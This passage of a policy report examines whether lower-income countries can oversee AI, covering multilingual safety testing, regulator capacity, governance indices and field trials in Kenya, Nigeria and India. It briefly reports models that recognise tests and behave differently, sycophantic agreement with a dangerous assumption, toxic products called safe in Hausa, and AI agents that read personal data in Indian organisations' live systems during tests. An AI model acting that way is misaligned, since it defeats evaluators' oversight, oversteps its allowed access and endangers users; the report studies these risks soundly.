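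*IndicGuard* (2026) offers similar evidence from South Asia. Its filters, each trained for a single language, correctly classified 86 percent of requests in English, 85 percent in Bengali and 84 percent in Urdu. Collecting the examples and paying for the training can therefore close much of the language gap. So far this has worked better for filters, which only have to recognise a harmful request, than for models that must also write a good answer.

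### Products that local firms build

Suppose a company in northern Nigeria builds a farming and health adviser on top of a foreign model. It adds its own instructions and documents, and its customers ask questions in Hausa about local products. The model's developer has tested the model but not the adviser, and may never have heard of the products. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites examples of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B recommending toxic local products in Hausa as safe for people.

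The usual safety tests would probably miss this kind of failure, because the farmer isn't asking for anything harmful. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing tests for checking only whether a model refuses, which overlooks cases where it goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. A model could pass such a test and still agree that a poisonous powder is good for a child's stomach.

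The company would have to run its own tests, and these cost more in Hausa than in English. A firm working in English can use another AI model to grade thousands of answers cheaply. In the tests by Akinode and colleagues, the AI judge's grades matched those of Hausa speakers only about 70 percent of the time, so the company would also need to pay people to read the answers. It could start with the African test sets, which are free to download. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) provides a similar set for Bengali, built around local harms. But none of these sets includes the company's own documents or the powders sold in its customers' markets.

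## How much capacity do lower-income countries have to oversee AI?

Most lower-income countries have some laws they could apply to AI, and a growing number have a national AI policy, but very few can test a frontier model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says many advanced economies lack the expertise too, so only a few governments could help.

### What a country must have and what it can borrow

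A regulator needs six things to oversee AI, and it can borrow part of each from abroad.

| What oversight takes | What a small regulator can borrow | What its own country must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The wording of another country's law | A law that local courts will apply |
| Specialist staff | Visiting experts, training, a regional testing team | A few officials who can read a test report, and speakers of local languages |
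| Money and computing power for tests | Rented computers, free software, grants | A budget that continues after the grant ends |
| Access to the model and its developer | Findings from a regulator that has access | Licences and contracts that oblige local suppliers to answer questions |
| Incident reporting | A standard form and an international database | Hospitals, banks and ministries that send in reports |
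| Power to enforce | Joint investigations with other regulators | The ability to fine a company or suspend its product |

A country can have more legal authority over AI than it appears to, because regulators can use laws that don't mention AI. The World Bank found that almost all of the 121 economies it looked at have a data-protection law, and that 43 require organisations to tell people when a computer has made a decision about them. In 2023, Kenya's data-protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, a service that scanned people's irises to give them a digital identity. That year, Senegal's commission refused to let a company monitor its employees with facial recognition. In January 2026, the Philippines used a 2012 cybercrime law to block Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexual images made without people's consent. It lifted the block five days later, after xAI strengthened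 the safeguards.

In all three cases, officials could decide by looking at what the product collected or produced. But to judge an X-ray assistant, they would need a local trial, which takes staff and money.

Many regulators in poor countries are short of money. The World Bank found that 43 percent of data-protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. It also assessed 53 economies against a minimum set of data-protection practices. Every income group fell short on putting the rules into effect, even where the laws were strong. Money alone doesn't solve the problem. A 2022 study by the Alan Turing Institute found that British regulators in health, finance and other fields lacked AI skills and coordinated poorly with one another.

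Computing power is less of an obstacle for simple tests. A regulator can send a few thousand questions to a hosted model through an ordinary customer account, though it still has to pay local speakers to check the answers. Agents are more expensive to test because testers have to build a realistic setting for them to work in.

Some governments learn by running a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which companies test products alongside officials. A review of six AI sandboxes, including ones in Rwanda and Mauritius, found them most useful for training regulators. Similar trials of financial technology cost from $25,000 to more than $1 million each. The World Bank warns that sandboxes can take staff away from basic supervision, and that companies may shape the rules if officials are passive.

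A small regulator that can afford only a few of these things should probably start with legal powers, a way for hospitals and banks to report problems, and two or three people who can understand a foreign test report. It can rely on foreign testing for a while, but nobody abroad can order a hospital in Malawi to switch off a product, and foreign testers won't hear about a missed diagnosis there unless someone in Malawi reports it.

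### Who gets to look inside the models?

A regulator's level of access determines what it can learn about a hosted model. Any customer can ask the model questions and record the answers, but only the developer can provide its internal test results, its records of misuse and its data on how people in a particular country use the product. Testers looking for hidden behaviour may also need to examine the model's internal activity while it runs.

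Safety tests that rely on customer-level access are becoming less reliable. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Some methods for detecting this use the model's internal activity, which outsiders can study in a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access. The panel also says that companies largely design the tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

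The evaluators with the best access work in or near the countries that build the models. Britain's AI Security Institute has published research on more than 30 frontier systems, and the United States has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Each answers to its own government. Developers also sign agreements giving inside access to private evaluators, such as METR in California and Apollo Research in London. A Zambian ministry can read what these evaluators publish, but none of them has a duty to warn it about a problem or to test models in the languages Zambians speak.

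Outsiders can study an open-weight model's internal activity without asking anyone, but they can't see the training data or the developer's test records unless the developer publishes them.

Trade agreements can reduce access further. The World Bank warns that digital trade deals increasingly stop governments from requiring companies to disclose source code or algorithms, citing the agreements between Indonesia and Australia and between Japan and Mongolia as examples. By contrast, article 24 of the African Continental Free Trade Area's protocol on digital trade preserves regulators' ability to inspect and audit algorithms when the public interest requires it, though this will help only countries that have someone able to do the audit.

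Even a regulator with clear legal powers may struggle against a large foreign company. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for breaking consumer-protection and privacy laws, and Meta then said it might leave the country. Rich countries have similar trouble when a company has little presence in them. Italy's data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million, but according to the World Bank, the fine remains unenforced and the company has not deleted the data.

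### The 24-country assessment

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 assessment is the most detailed recent attempt to measure whether countries are prepared to govern frontier AI. It covers 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries, and three in a combined lower-middle- and low-income group: Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Researchers looked for public evidence of laws, institutions and standards in place on 31 August 2026. They also counted records of enforcement and other actions from January 2024 onwards.

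They organised the evidence into six dimensions: institutions, technical evaluation, verification and compliance, risk monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. They graded each country on 22 indicators across these dimensions, from S (the highest) down to D. The researchers describe a country with an S or an A as having "relatively stable arrangements". They didn't combine the grades into an overall score or rank the countries.

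The table gives the share of all 24 countries with an S or an A on half of the indicators.

| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
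| Independent verification and compliance reviews | More than 40% |
| Emergency response and recovery | Around 40% |
| Adversarial testing, system tests and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Recognising certificates and enforcing rules across borders | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controls on deployment | About a fifth |

The grading rules explain part of this pattern. A country can get an A for standards if it has published national AI standards, takes part in the main international committee and has a work plan. The national standards can be exact copies of international ones, and a standards office can meet the requirements mostly with paperwork. To get an A for testing, a country generally needs published results from tests of whole AI systems or agents, which require people who know how to make a model fail.

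Roughly six of the 24 countries have incident reporting, a poor result for a sample in which more than half the countries are rich. Incident reporting doesn't require expensive computers, so this may be one of the cheaper gaps to close. The main difficulty is persuading hospitals and companies to report their own mistakes.

The three lower-income countries did about as well overall as the upper-middle-income group, and both groups were far behind the high-income countries. The lower-income countries were especially weak in technical evaluation and in accountability, which includes deciding who is responsible when an AI agent or an open-weight model causes harm.

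Three countries are too few to represent the whole lower-income group, and these three are unusual. India has a large software industry, and Egypt ranks first in Africa in another index of AI readiness. Malawi or Bangladesh might look different. The group would also have included Viet Nam under the previous year's income classification.

Relying on public documents could bias the results either way. A ministry that does useful work without publishing it gets no credit, while a well-written policy that nobody follows can raise a grade, although some indicators require records of real action. The researchers left out general data-protection and cybersecurity laws, which poorer countries may depend on most, but they counted decisions about specific AI products, such as a ban, even when a data-protection authority made them.

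The grades also count work by companies and universities. For example, a country's grade for technical evaluation can improve if its developers publish safety tests of their models. This makes it harder for a country without developers to do well, and in a country with several, it can make the government look capable of work that only the companies can do.

The index assesses China, and its writing team came from Chinese institutions. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei were among the contributors. One of the project's three leaders is at Cambridge, in another assessed country, and other contributors came from Sri Lanka, Brazil and the African alliance Smart Africa. These links to assessed countries are less worrying than they would be in an index based on expert opinion, because the published grading rules let outsiders check individual judgements.

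### Do governance scores follow income?

Other indices cover many more countries but measure different things. The consultancy Oxford Insights rates how ready 195 governments are to use AI, based partly on infrastructure and the country's AI industry. The Global Index on Responsible AI, by Adams and colleagues, rates how well countries' policies and institutions protect people's rights. The average score in the index's 2026 edition was about 35 out of 100, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

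The two can differ sharply. The table combines the Global Center on AI Governance's scores with Oxford Insights' 2025 rankings, as reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) and *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* (Middle East AI News).

| Country | Oxford Insights rank, out of 195 | Responsible AI score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
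| China | 6 | 43.6 |
| Singapore | 7 | 45.2 |
| South Korea | 8 | 47.7 |
| Japan | 14 | 55.7 |
| Egypt | 51 | 41.3 |

The two indices rank the four East and Southeast Asian countries in opposite orders. Oxford Insights gave Egypt 100 out of 100 for policy capacity, the same score as Britain and Australia, but only 57.5 overall.

Neither index is a good measure of whether a regulator can test a model. Nigeria scored 45.9 for responsible AI, slightly above Singapore. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* (2026) says Nigeria earned recognition for its work on AI literacy and children's rights. These are good reasons for a higher score in a human-rights index. But Singapore has run international safety tests, so a government wanting help with a medical model would do better to ask Singapore.

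The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index is broader still, combining digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. A World Bank analysis of the 2023 data looked at countries that scored higher than the complexity of their economies would predict. In every income group, regulation and ethics contributed most to the difference. Regulation may therefore depend less on a country's level of development than the other parts of the index do, though the data predate most of today's AI laws.

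Misra and colleagues found that AI use closely follows income. Governance scores for responsible AI also differ greatly between rich and poor countries, averaging 55 in the Global North, 27 in the Global South and 22 in Africa. The North's average is about twice the South's, compared with 1.8 times for AI use, although the two sources may define the groups differently.

Countries depart more from this pattern in governance than in AI use. AI use is several times as common in Singapore as in Nigeria, yet the two have nearly the same governance score. Kyrgyzstan, a lower-middle-income country, scored 51.6, higher than South Korea. CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* notes that some middle-income countries also do comparatively well in that index, while some richer ones do worse because their policies are fragmented. But Nigeria and Kyrgyzstan are among the best performers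 in their regions. Only six of the 39 African countries in the responsible AI index scored above the world average.

Governance scores probably follow income, but less closely than AI use does. One reason is that a determined government can write a policy in a year or two without the country first getting richer. Enforcement is harder to improve that quickly without more income. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) says many middle-income countries have public awareness and good intentions but struggle to enforce rules and coordinate agencies.

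The South is catching up proportionally in the range of its policies. Between the two editions of the responsible AI index, the average number of topics covered by a country's policies rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North. The gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4, but the North went from covering 3.3 times as many topics as the South to 2.4 times as many. The North-to-South ratio for AI use has hardly changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that national strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago.

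Much of this growth is on paper. Most of the South's policies are not binding, and the Global Center on AI Governance found evidence that governments had begun to carry out only 45 percent of them. New institutions take time to build, even in large countries. In February 2026, the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026) reported that India was still setting up its AI Governance Group and AI Safety Institute.

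None of these indices shows when a country became able to test a product and order it withdrawn, so they can't be used to calculate an oversight lag. A country's score may rise because it is getting closer to being able to do this, or only because its government has published another strategy.

### Ways to pool capacity

Countries that can't afford a full testing team can share the work.

**Joint testing** divides the work between countries. In the ten-language test, for example, Kenya contributed Kiswahili-speaking reviewers, whom richer partners couldn't easily have supplied. The network behind that test, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has also run joint tests of agents and published areas of agreement on how to automate evaluations. But a joint test covers only the models and languages its members choose.

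**Accepting another country's evaluation** saves more work, as it does with medicines. The World Internet Conference recommends starting with joint tests and an exchange of methods, then gradually exploring whether countries can recognise one another's results. This gradual approach makes sense while countries classify risks differently and test models under different conditions. A usable evaluation would have to identify the exact version tested, the languages covered and the safeguards in place. The safeguards matter because a test with every filter running shows little about an open-weight copy that has no filters.

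**Regional bodies** could employ specialists whom no single member could afford. If a competent testing team needs ten people, ten countries could share one for about the cost of one salary each. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions regional safety institutes as an option. Africa has the beginnings of a political structure for one. In April 2025, 49 African countries and the African Union endorsed a declaration on AI that calls for safeguards to protect people's rights. Smart Africa, an alliance of 42 countries, has created an Africa AI Council to give various groups a say in policy. But the declaration isn't binding, and the council advises on policy rather than testing AI systems. A regional institute would depend on its members to enforce its findings, and, as with shared aviation agencies, each member would still need some staff of its own.

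**Sharing tools** is the cheapest option. Many test sets and testing programs are free to download, including the African-language ones, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published a common format for incident reports. If Ghana and Kenya both used it, they could more easily discover that the same product had failed in both places. But tools need upkeep, and the World Internet Conference argues that countries should be able to maintain borrowed ones themselves. A regional body could keep some test questions out of models' training data by sharing them only with its members.

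Regulators can also pool their enforcement powers. More than 130 data-protection authorities coordinate through the Global Privacy Assembly, which set up a group for cross-border enforcement in 2021. Australia and Britain, both rich countries with experienced regulators, investigated Clearview AI together. A joint investigation would probably help a group of African authorities more, because a company that might leave one small market is less likely to leave ten.

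The World Bank uses the term *isomorphic mimicry* for copying another country's practices without the capacity to carry them out. Pooling can make this worse if a country joins networks but has no staff to read the information they share. Participation in international mechanisms is already one of the stronger indicators in the 24-country assessment, but fewer than 30 percent of the countries have stable arrangements for exchanging warnings and holding joint exercises.

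### Can a borrowed evaluation fit local conditions?

Critics argue that borrowed evaluations test the wrong things. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the example of a safety test designed in London, which may include email fraud but not an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language. The panel also reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Testing the same medical software in English would not reveal this error. Akinode and colleagues found that just rewriting harmful requests to involve African places and institutions made some models much less safe, even in English.

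The critics also worry about dependence. A ministry that always accepts foreign results has little reason to train its own testers, and without them it can't tell when those results are wrong or out of date. The foreign institute also chooses what to test, and may focus mostly on threats to its own country. It may stop sharing results after an election or a trade dispute. China and the United States have each helped found an international body that deals with AI standards or testing, so a small country's choice of evaluator may look like a choice of ally.

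Supporters of borrowing evaluations reply that most small countries have no equally good local evaluation to use instead. These countries can also borrow selectively. A model's ability to help someone write malicious software is much the same in Dhaka as in London, and the tests for it are expensive and sometimes secret, so a regulator could accept the foreign result. Whether the model understands Bengali medical terms or works with a district hospital's old X-ray machine depends on local conditions, and a small team can often test this cheaply. The regulator could require the supplier to pay for that local trial.

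This reply largely resolves the concern about local conditions, provided the regulator requires the local trial. It is less effective against the concern about dependence, because nothing currently obliges a foreign testing institute to keep sharing its results. Countries could reduce this risk by using evaluations from more than one institute and by sending their own staff to work on joint tests, as Kenya did. When they return, those staff can repeat part of a test on an open-weight model, or at least notice when a report describes a model version that their hospitals no longer use.

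## What has happened when AI was deployed where oversight is thin?

In trials in Kenya and Nigeria, AI helped clinicians write better treatment plans and seems to have helped students learn English, but it appears to have cost some struggling business owners money. The worst documented harm comes from an older kind of software, which the Indian state of Telangana used to help decide who could buy subsidised food.

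### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red alert before continuing but can ignore its advice.

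In 2024, Penda tried a version of the tool that commented only when officers asked. Its staff reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but officers used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits. In January 2025, Penda gave a version that ran automatically to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports results from nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits.

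Officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. That works out to a drop from about 35 to 29 percent of visits for diagnostic errors, and from about 57 to 49 percent for treatment errors. At the clinics' usual volume, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year.

OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of the co-authors and chose the physicians who rated the visits. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. They also saw only what officers had written down, and a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes may improve the notes more than the care. The physicians' ratings showed a 13 percent reduction in treatment errors, while GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22 percent reduction, so a regulator that relied on an AI grader could overestimate the benefit. When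 Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group were no better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A second trial tested whether patients recovered better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation paid for it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Researchers from outside Penda led the trial, though some Penda staff were co-authors.

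Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23 percent lower in the AI group. The margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial didn't show that patients recovered better. It did confirm that officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

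Experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 92 percent as safe or mostly safe and 4 percent as at least somewhat unsafe. Officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases, and the experts considered 72 percent of the officers' decisions about it unjustified. Since most of the advice was good, the officers' usual mistake was probably following too little of it.

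Neither study found a case in which the tool's advice harmed a patient. Two patients died in cases that the first study reviewed. One was a young adult with chest pain whose officer didn't have access to the tool. It was running silently for comparison and had raised several red alerts that nobody could see. The other was a baby with low oxygen whose officer did have access, but in those first weeks red alerts didn't reliably appear on screen.

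The tool may also have prevented serious harm that the trial was too small to measure. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a Penda officer who says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in events as rare as hospital admissions and deaths. They warn that, for the same reason, their trial can't rule out rare harms.

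### Business advice by WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned Kenyan business owners either a GPT-4 adviser or an online training guide. The researchers give more detail in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The trial ran from May to November 2023 with 640 owners, 80 percent of whom had never used generative AI. Owners with the adviser reached it through WhatsApp and could ask it anything about their business.

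On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue or profit. But among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than most, those with the adviser did nearly 10 percent worse than those without it. Owners of stronger businesses may have gained 15 percent or more, though the paper reports this gain with less confidence than the loss.

Both groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. The weaker ones more often acted on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which shrank their margins or raised their costs without bringing in enough customers. The stronger ones chose ideas that suited their business. For example, one car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to people waiting for their cars.

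The researchers supplied the safeguards by instructing the model to stick to business and avoid expensive ideas, and by warning owners that some of its advice might be wrong. Nobody checked the advice before an owner acted on it. The usual safety tests, which look for dangerous answers, would have missed the problem too. An owner who lost money would have had no way to know that the model's advice was the cause. The researchers found the loss only because they had a comparison group and looked at weaker and stronger businesses separately.

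### After-school tutoring in Nigeria

In June and July 2024, students aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4, to practise English. They worked in pairs for up to twelve 90-minute sessions after school. For *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) chose the participants by lottery from volunteers.

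Students who won a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English at the end, which is more than most education programmes in poorer countries achieve. Their overall score rose by 0.31, but that test also included questions about AI, which the other students had less reason to learn. On the schools' ordinary end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions did, they scored 0.21 higher. Stronger and better-off students gained the most.

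Teachers provided much of the supervision. The World Bank team trained them for three days and gave them opening prompts to make the chatbot act as a tutor instead of giving out answers. Teachers also walked around the room to keep students on task. This supervision probably mattered, because a Turkish study that De Simone and colleagues cite found that students who relied too heavily on a chatbot could learn less.

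The gains are less certain than they look. Only 422 of the 657 students with a place took the final test, and only 337 of the 671 without one. The gain remained positive when the researchers allowed for these dropouts, but without the largest school, the gain in the overall score falls to 0.16 and is only marginally significant. The comparison group also had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of up to 18 hours of additional supervised study. Any well-run after-school class might have produced some of the gain.

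### Food rations in Telangana

Telangana introduced its system, Samagra Vedika, in 2016, before frontier models existed. It uses machine learning to match a person's records across as many as 30 government databases, where the same name and address may be spelled differently. Such software typically discards pairs of records that clearly belong to different people, scores how similar the remaining pairs are, and then groups the records that seem to describe one person (Amnesty International, 2024). If the combined record shows a car, the family can't have a card for subsidised food.

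The system wrongly matched Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation first published by Al Jazeera. Syed Ali's widow, Bismillah Bee, traced the car's real owner. Officials accepted that the software was wrong but then rejected her because of her family's income, though it was below the limit. By January 2024 she had been without subsidised food for more than seven years.

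Telangana cancelled 1.86 million food ration cards between 2014 and 2019, a period that began before the state started using the software. It also rejected about 142,000 new applications without notice. The Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reports that India's Supreme Court ordered the state in April 2022 to check the cancelled cards in person. By that July, officials had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 requests for a new check and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed. The state had said that the software linked a car or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

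If 7.5 percent of all 1.9 million cancellations in the court case were wrong, about 140,000 households lost their cards unfairly. The real number could be lower, because families with a strong case may have been more likely to ask for a new check, or higher, because others may never have heard that they could. According to the Pulitzer Center, officials often sided with the software even when families had proof. Some approvals may also have corrected human mistakes.

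A senior Telangana official defended the system, saying that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That criticism is fair, and without an error rate for those checks, nobody can say whether the software made more mistakes. But under the old method, a family could at least argue with a local official who knew why they had been refused. The state wouldn't release the software's code, saying that the company that made it had rights over it. Amnesty International tried to audit the software but couldn't get enough access to finish. In January 2024 the state was using the same technology to issue new cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

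India has since had a similar problem with a facial recognition app, which isn't a frontier model either. BOOM's *AI facial recognition is denying food to pregnant women across India* reports that, since July 2025, health workers have had to turn away women whose faces the app couldn't match to identity photos taken years earlier.

### Agents and chatbots in government

Published evaluations of AI agents in public services or finance in lower-income countries are hard to find, even for 2026. The better-documented cases from that year are accidents, attacks and officials' misuse of chatbots.

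In October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed that agents from several AI developers had entered Indian organisations' live systems during tests on the open internet. The agents used passwords and settings the organisations had left exposed, and read personal data and confidential records. According to Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), which summarises reports by TechCrunch and The Hindu, the organisations couldn't detect the access themselves. CERT-In learned of it from the developers' voluntary reports and its own searches. The same month, Whitehead (2026) reported in *ISS* that attackers had used AI agents to break into a North African government database and expose more than 300,000 identity records.

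Officials also use ordinary chatbots without any formal project. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which material made up by AI embarrassed governments, including one in South Africa, an upper-middle-income country. *The ghost in the bureaucracy* (Moloto, 2026), an opinion piece rather than an evaluation, argues that African governments are rushing to automate public services and warns of harm from systems such as GovBot, on Kenya's e-Citizen platform. Researchers rarely measure this kind of everyday deployment.

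### What separated good results from bad

| Case | Who could overrule the AI | How it was introduced | Who measured the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda clinics | The clinical officer, at every alert | A review of 100 cases, then half the officers | Penda and OpenAI, then outside researchers |
| Kenyan business adviser | The owner, without expert help | A trial with 640 owners | The researchers who built the adviser |
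| Nigerian tutoring | Students, with a teacher in the room | Nine schools for six weeks | The World Bank team, and the schools' own exam |
| Telangana food cards | Officials, if they gave reasons and evidence | A pilot in 2016, then most welfare schemes by 2018 | The state, then reporters and a court-ordered check |

A person made the final decision in all four cases, so human involvement alone doesn't explain the results. The person's training and the default outcome probably matter more. A Penda officer's own plan stood unless the officer changed it. In Telangana, officials had to justify disagreeing with the software in writing, so a busy official had good reason to accept a refusal. Kenyan business owners were free to reject bad advice, but the weaker ones seem to have had trouble recognising it.

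Penda's results improved after launch. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4 percent lower in the AI group, which could have been chance. Officers who could see the software's red alerts left them unresolved about as often as colleagues who couldn't. Penda's managers then found that the software had become too slow at busy times and that some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. They fixed the software and coached the officers, and the reduction grew to 13 percent. Because they made these changes together, the study can't show which helped most. But a clinic that installed the tool without these changes might have seen very little benefit.

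Telangana also ran a pilot. A pilot helps only if someone counts the errors and can stop the expansion, but the first large check of the state's refusals came six years later, under a court order.

An appeal matters most when a system can take something away from people. A Penda patient who doubted the advice could go to another clinic, but a family in Telangana without a food card could not get one elsewhere. The family had to prove that the software was wrong, often without knowing which record had caused the refusal. A simple remedy would be to keep supplying food until an official had visited the home, although some ineligible families would then get cheap rice for a few more weeks.

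The four cases differ in technology, setting and stakes, so they can't show how much each safeguard contributed. Telangana also used its system to find people to remove, while the other three offered help that people could refuse. Better supervision might not have made up for that difference in purpose.

Regulators supplied few of the safeguards. Kenya's health ministry, its digital health agency and an ethics committee approved the first Penda study, but Penda's own managers did the daily checking. Much of that official scrutiny applied because Penda was doing research, and a clinic chain that simply bought the same tool might have faced much less. In Telangana, the pressure came from a local charity, journalists and the Supreme Court, years after families had lost their food.

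### Why careful trials don't show ordinary use

Organisations that can run a good trial are usually also better than average at the other things a safe deployment needs. Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and had a system for reporting patient harm since 2020. Its managers could review what the model had told officers in more than 8,000 exchanges a day. Many public clinics, however, keep paper records. Agweyu and colleagues warn that results from one private network in a city may not apply to rural or government clinics.

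The trials could understate or overstate how much the tool would help in a weaker clinic. Penda's care was already relatively good, so a weaker clinic would have more errors for the tool to catch, but also fewer people able to notice when the tool was wrong. The trials can't show which effect would be larger.

The Nigerian trial used only schools with computer labs, and monitors recorded attendance, power cuts and internet failures. A ministry that extended the programme to thousands of schools couldn't monitor each one as closely. The Kenyan business trial was closer to ordinary use because owners could use the adviser as they liked, without supervision. It was also the trial in which some participants did worse, although one trial isn't enough to establish a pattern.

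Researchers also tend to study new uses that someone hopes will work. Few organisations would pay for a randomised trial of a benefits system that an agency bought mainly to save money. So published trials probably make AI in lower-income countries look better than it is. Newspaper investigations probably have the opposite bias, because they begin with a complaint.

### Why incident databases can't settle the question

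Public databases of AI incidents might seem to offer a way to compare countries. They are built mainly from press reports, most of them in English, and few countries require anyone to report an incident. The number of entries for a country therefore depends on much more than how often AI harms people there:

recorded incidents = harmful events × share that someone notices × share that the press reports × share of those reports that the database's editors find

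Suppose AI harms one in 10,000 users in a rich country and three in 10,000 in a poor one. If a tenth of cases in the rich country reach the database but only a hundredth of those in the poor country do, the database will show more than three times as many incidents per user in the rich country, even though users there are a third as likely to be harmed.

The Indian cases show how large these losses could be. The organisations whose data AI agents read in 2026 didn't know, so they had nothing to report. Bismillah Bee knew she had lost her food card but had to find out for herself whose car was on her record. The Telangana investigation took months and relied on interviews, official documents and outside funding. Many places have no reporter with the time or money to do the same. Rebelo (2025), who studied how journalism can hold India's welfare technology to account, finds that these systems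 often create new barriers for the people they are meant to help. India at least has a large press, some of it in English, and a law that entitles people to request government records. A similar error in a country without these advantages might never appear in a database.

A country with few entries in AI incident databases may have little AI, safe AI or little reporting. A high count could even be a good sign if it means patients complain and journalists investigate. The databases are still useful for learning what kinds of failure to look for, because a product that fails in one country may be on sale in another.

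A ministry could estimate its own error rate by drawing 400 decisions at random and having someone check each of them in person. If 7.5 percent were wrong, the estimate would usually be accurate to within about 2.6 percentage points. The inspectors would need transport and a few weeks, but they wouldn't need the software company's permission.

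## Does arriving late make AI deployment safer or more dangerous?

AI that arrives late is safer for a country if its regulator is ready soon after heavy use begins. If AI arrives within a few years and oversight takes a decade to develop, the country may be worse protected than the countries that adopted it first. Adopting AI late does little to protect a country from attackers who already have it.

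### Why late could be safer

Early adopters find many of an AI system's faults. By the time a district hospital in Malawi buys an X-ray assistant, hospitals elsewhere may have used it for years and told the developer about its mistakes. The health ministry can copy a law that has worked elsewhere, and it can learn from Telangana's problems with automating food cards before it automates any benefits. Its medicines regulator can rely on another country's review, as Zambia's did for an HIV drug. But early users only report the faults they come across, and users in Boston are unlikely to notice that a model misunderstands Hausa.

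A late country may also get some warning of misuse. The AI policy researcher Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that once a developer has built a model with a dangerous ability, the cost of building a similar one falls quickly. Often only a couple of years pass before a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a good gaming chip. Toner calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer*, when people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare, for example by training power grid operators or building better security tools.

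Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of a risky ability, and researchers can forecast such abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Toner thinks that trying to stop an ability from spreading at all would become more invasive and less effective as the cost fell. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, inspectors and decades of diplomacy. Even that was enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium, while copying a model's weights takes no scarce material.

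*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. Societies can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage afterwards. If fraudsters use cloned voices, a phone company could block their numbers, a bank could call customers back before moving their money, and an insurer could repay the victims. These measures don't require control over the model, so a country that builds no AI can take them too.

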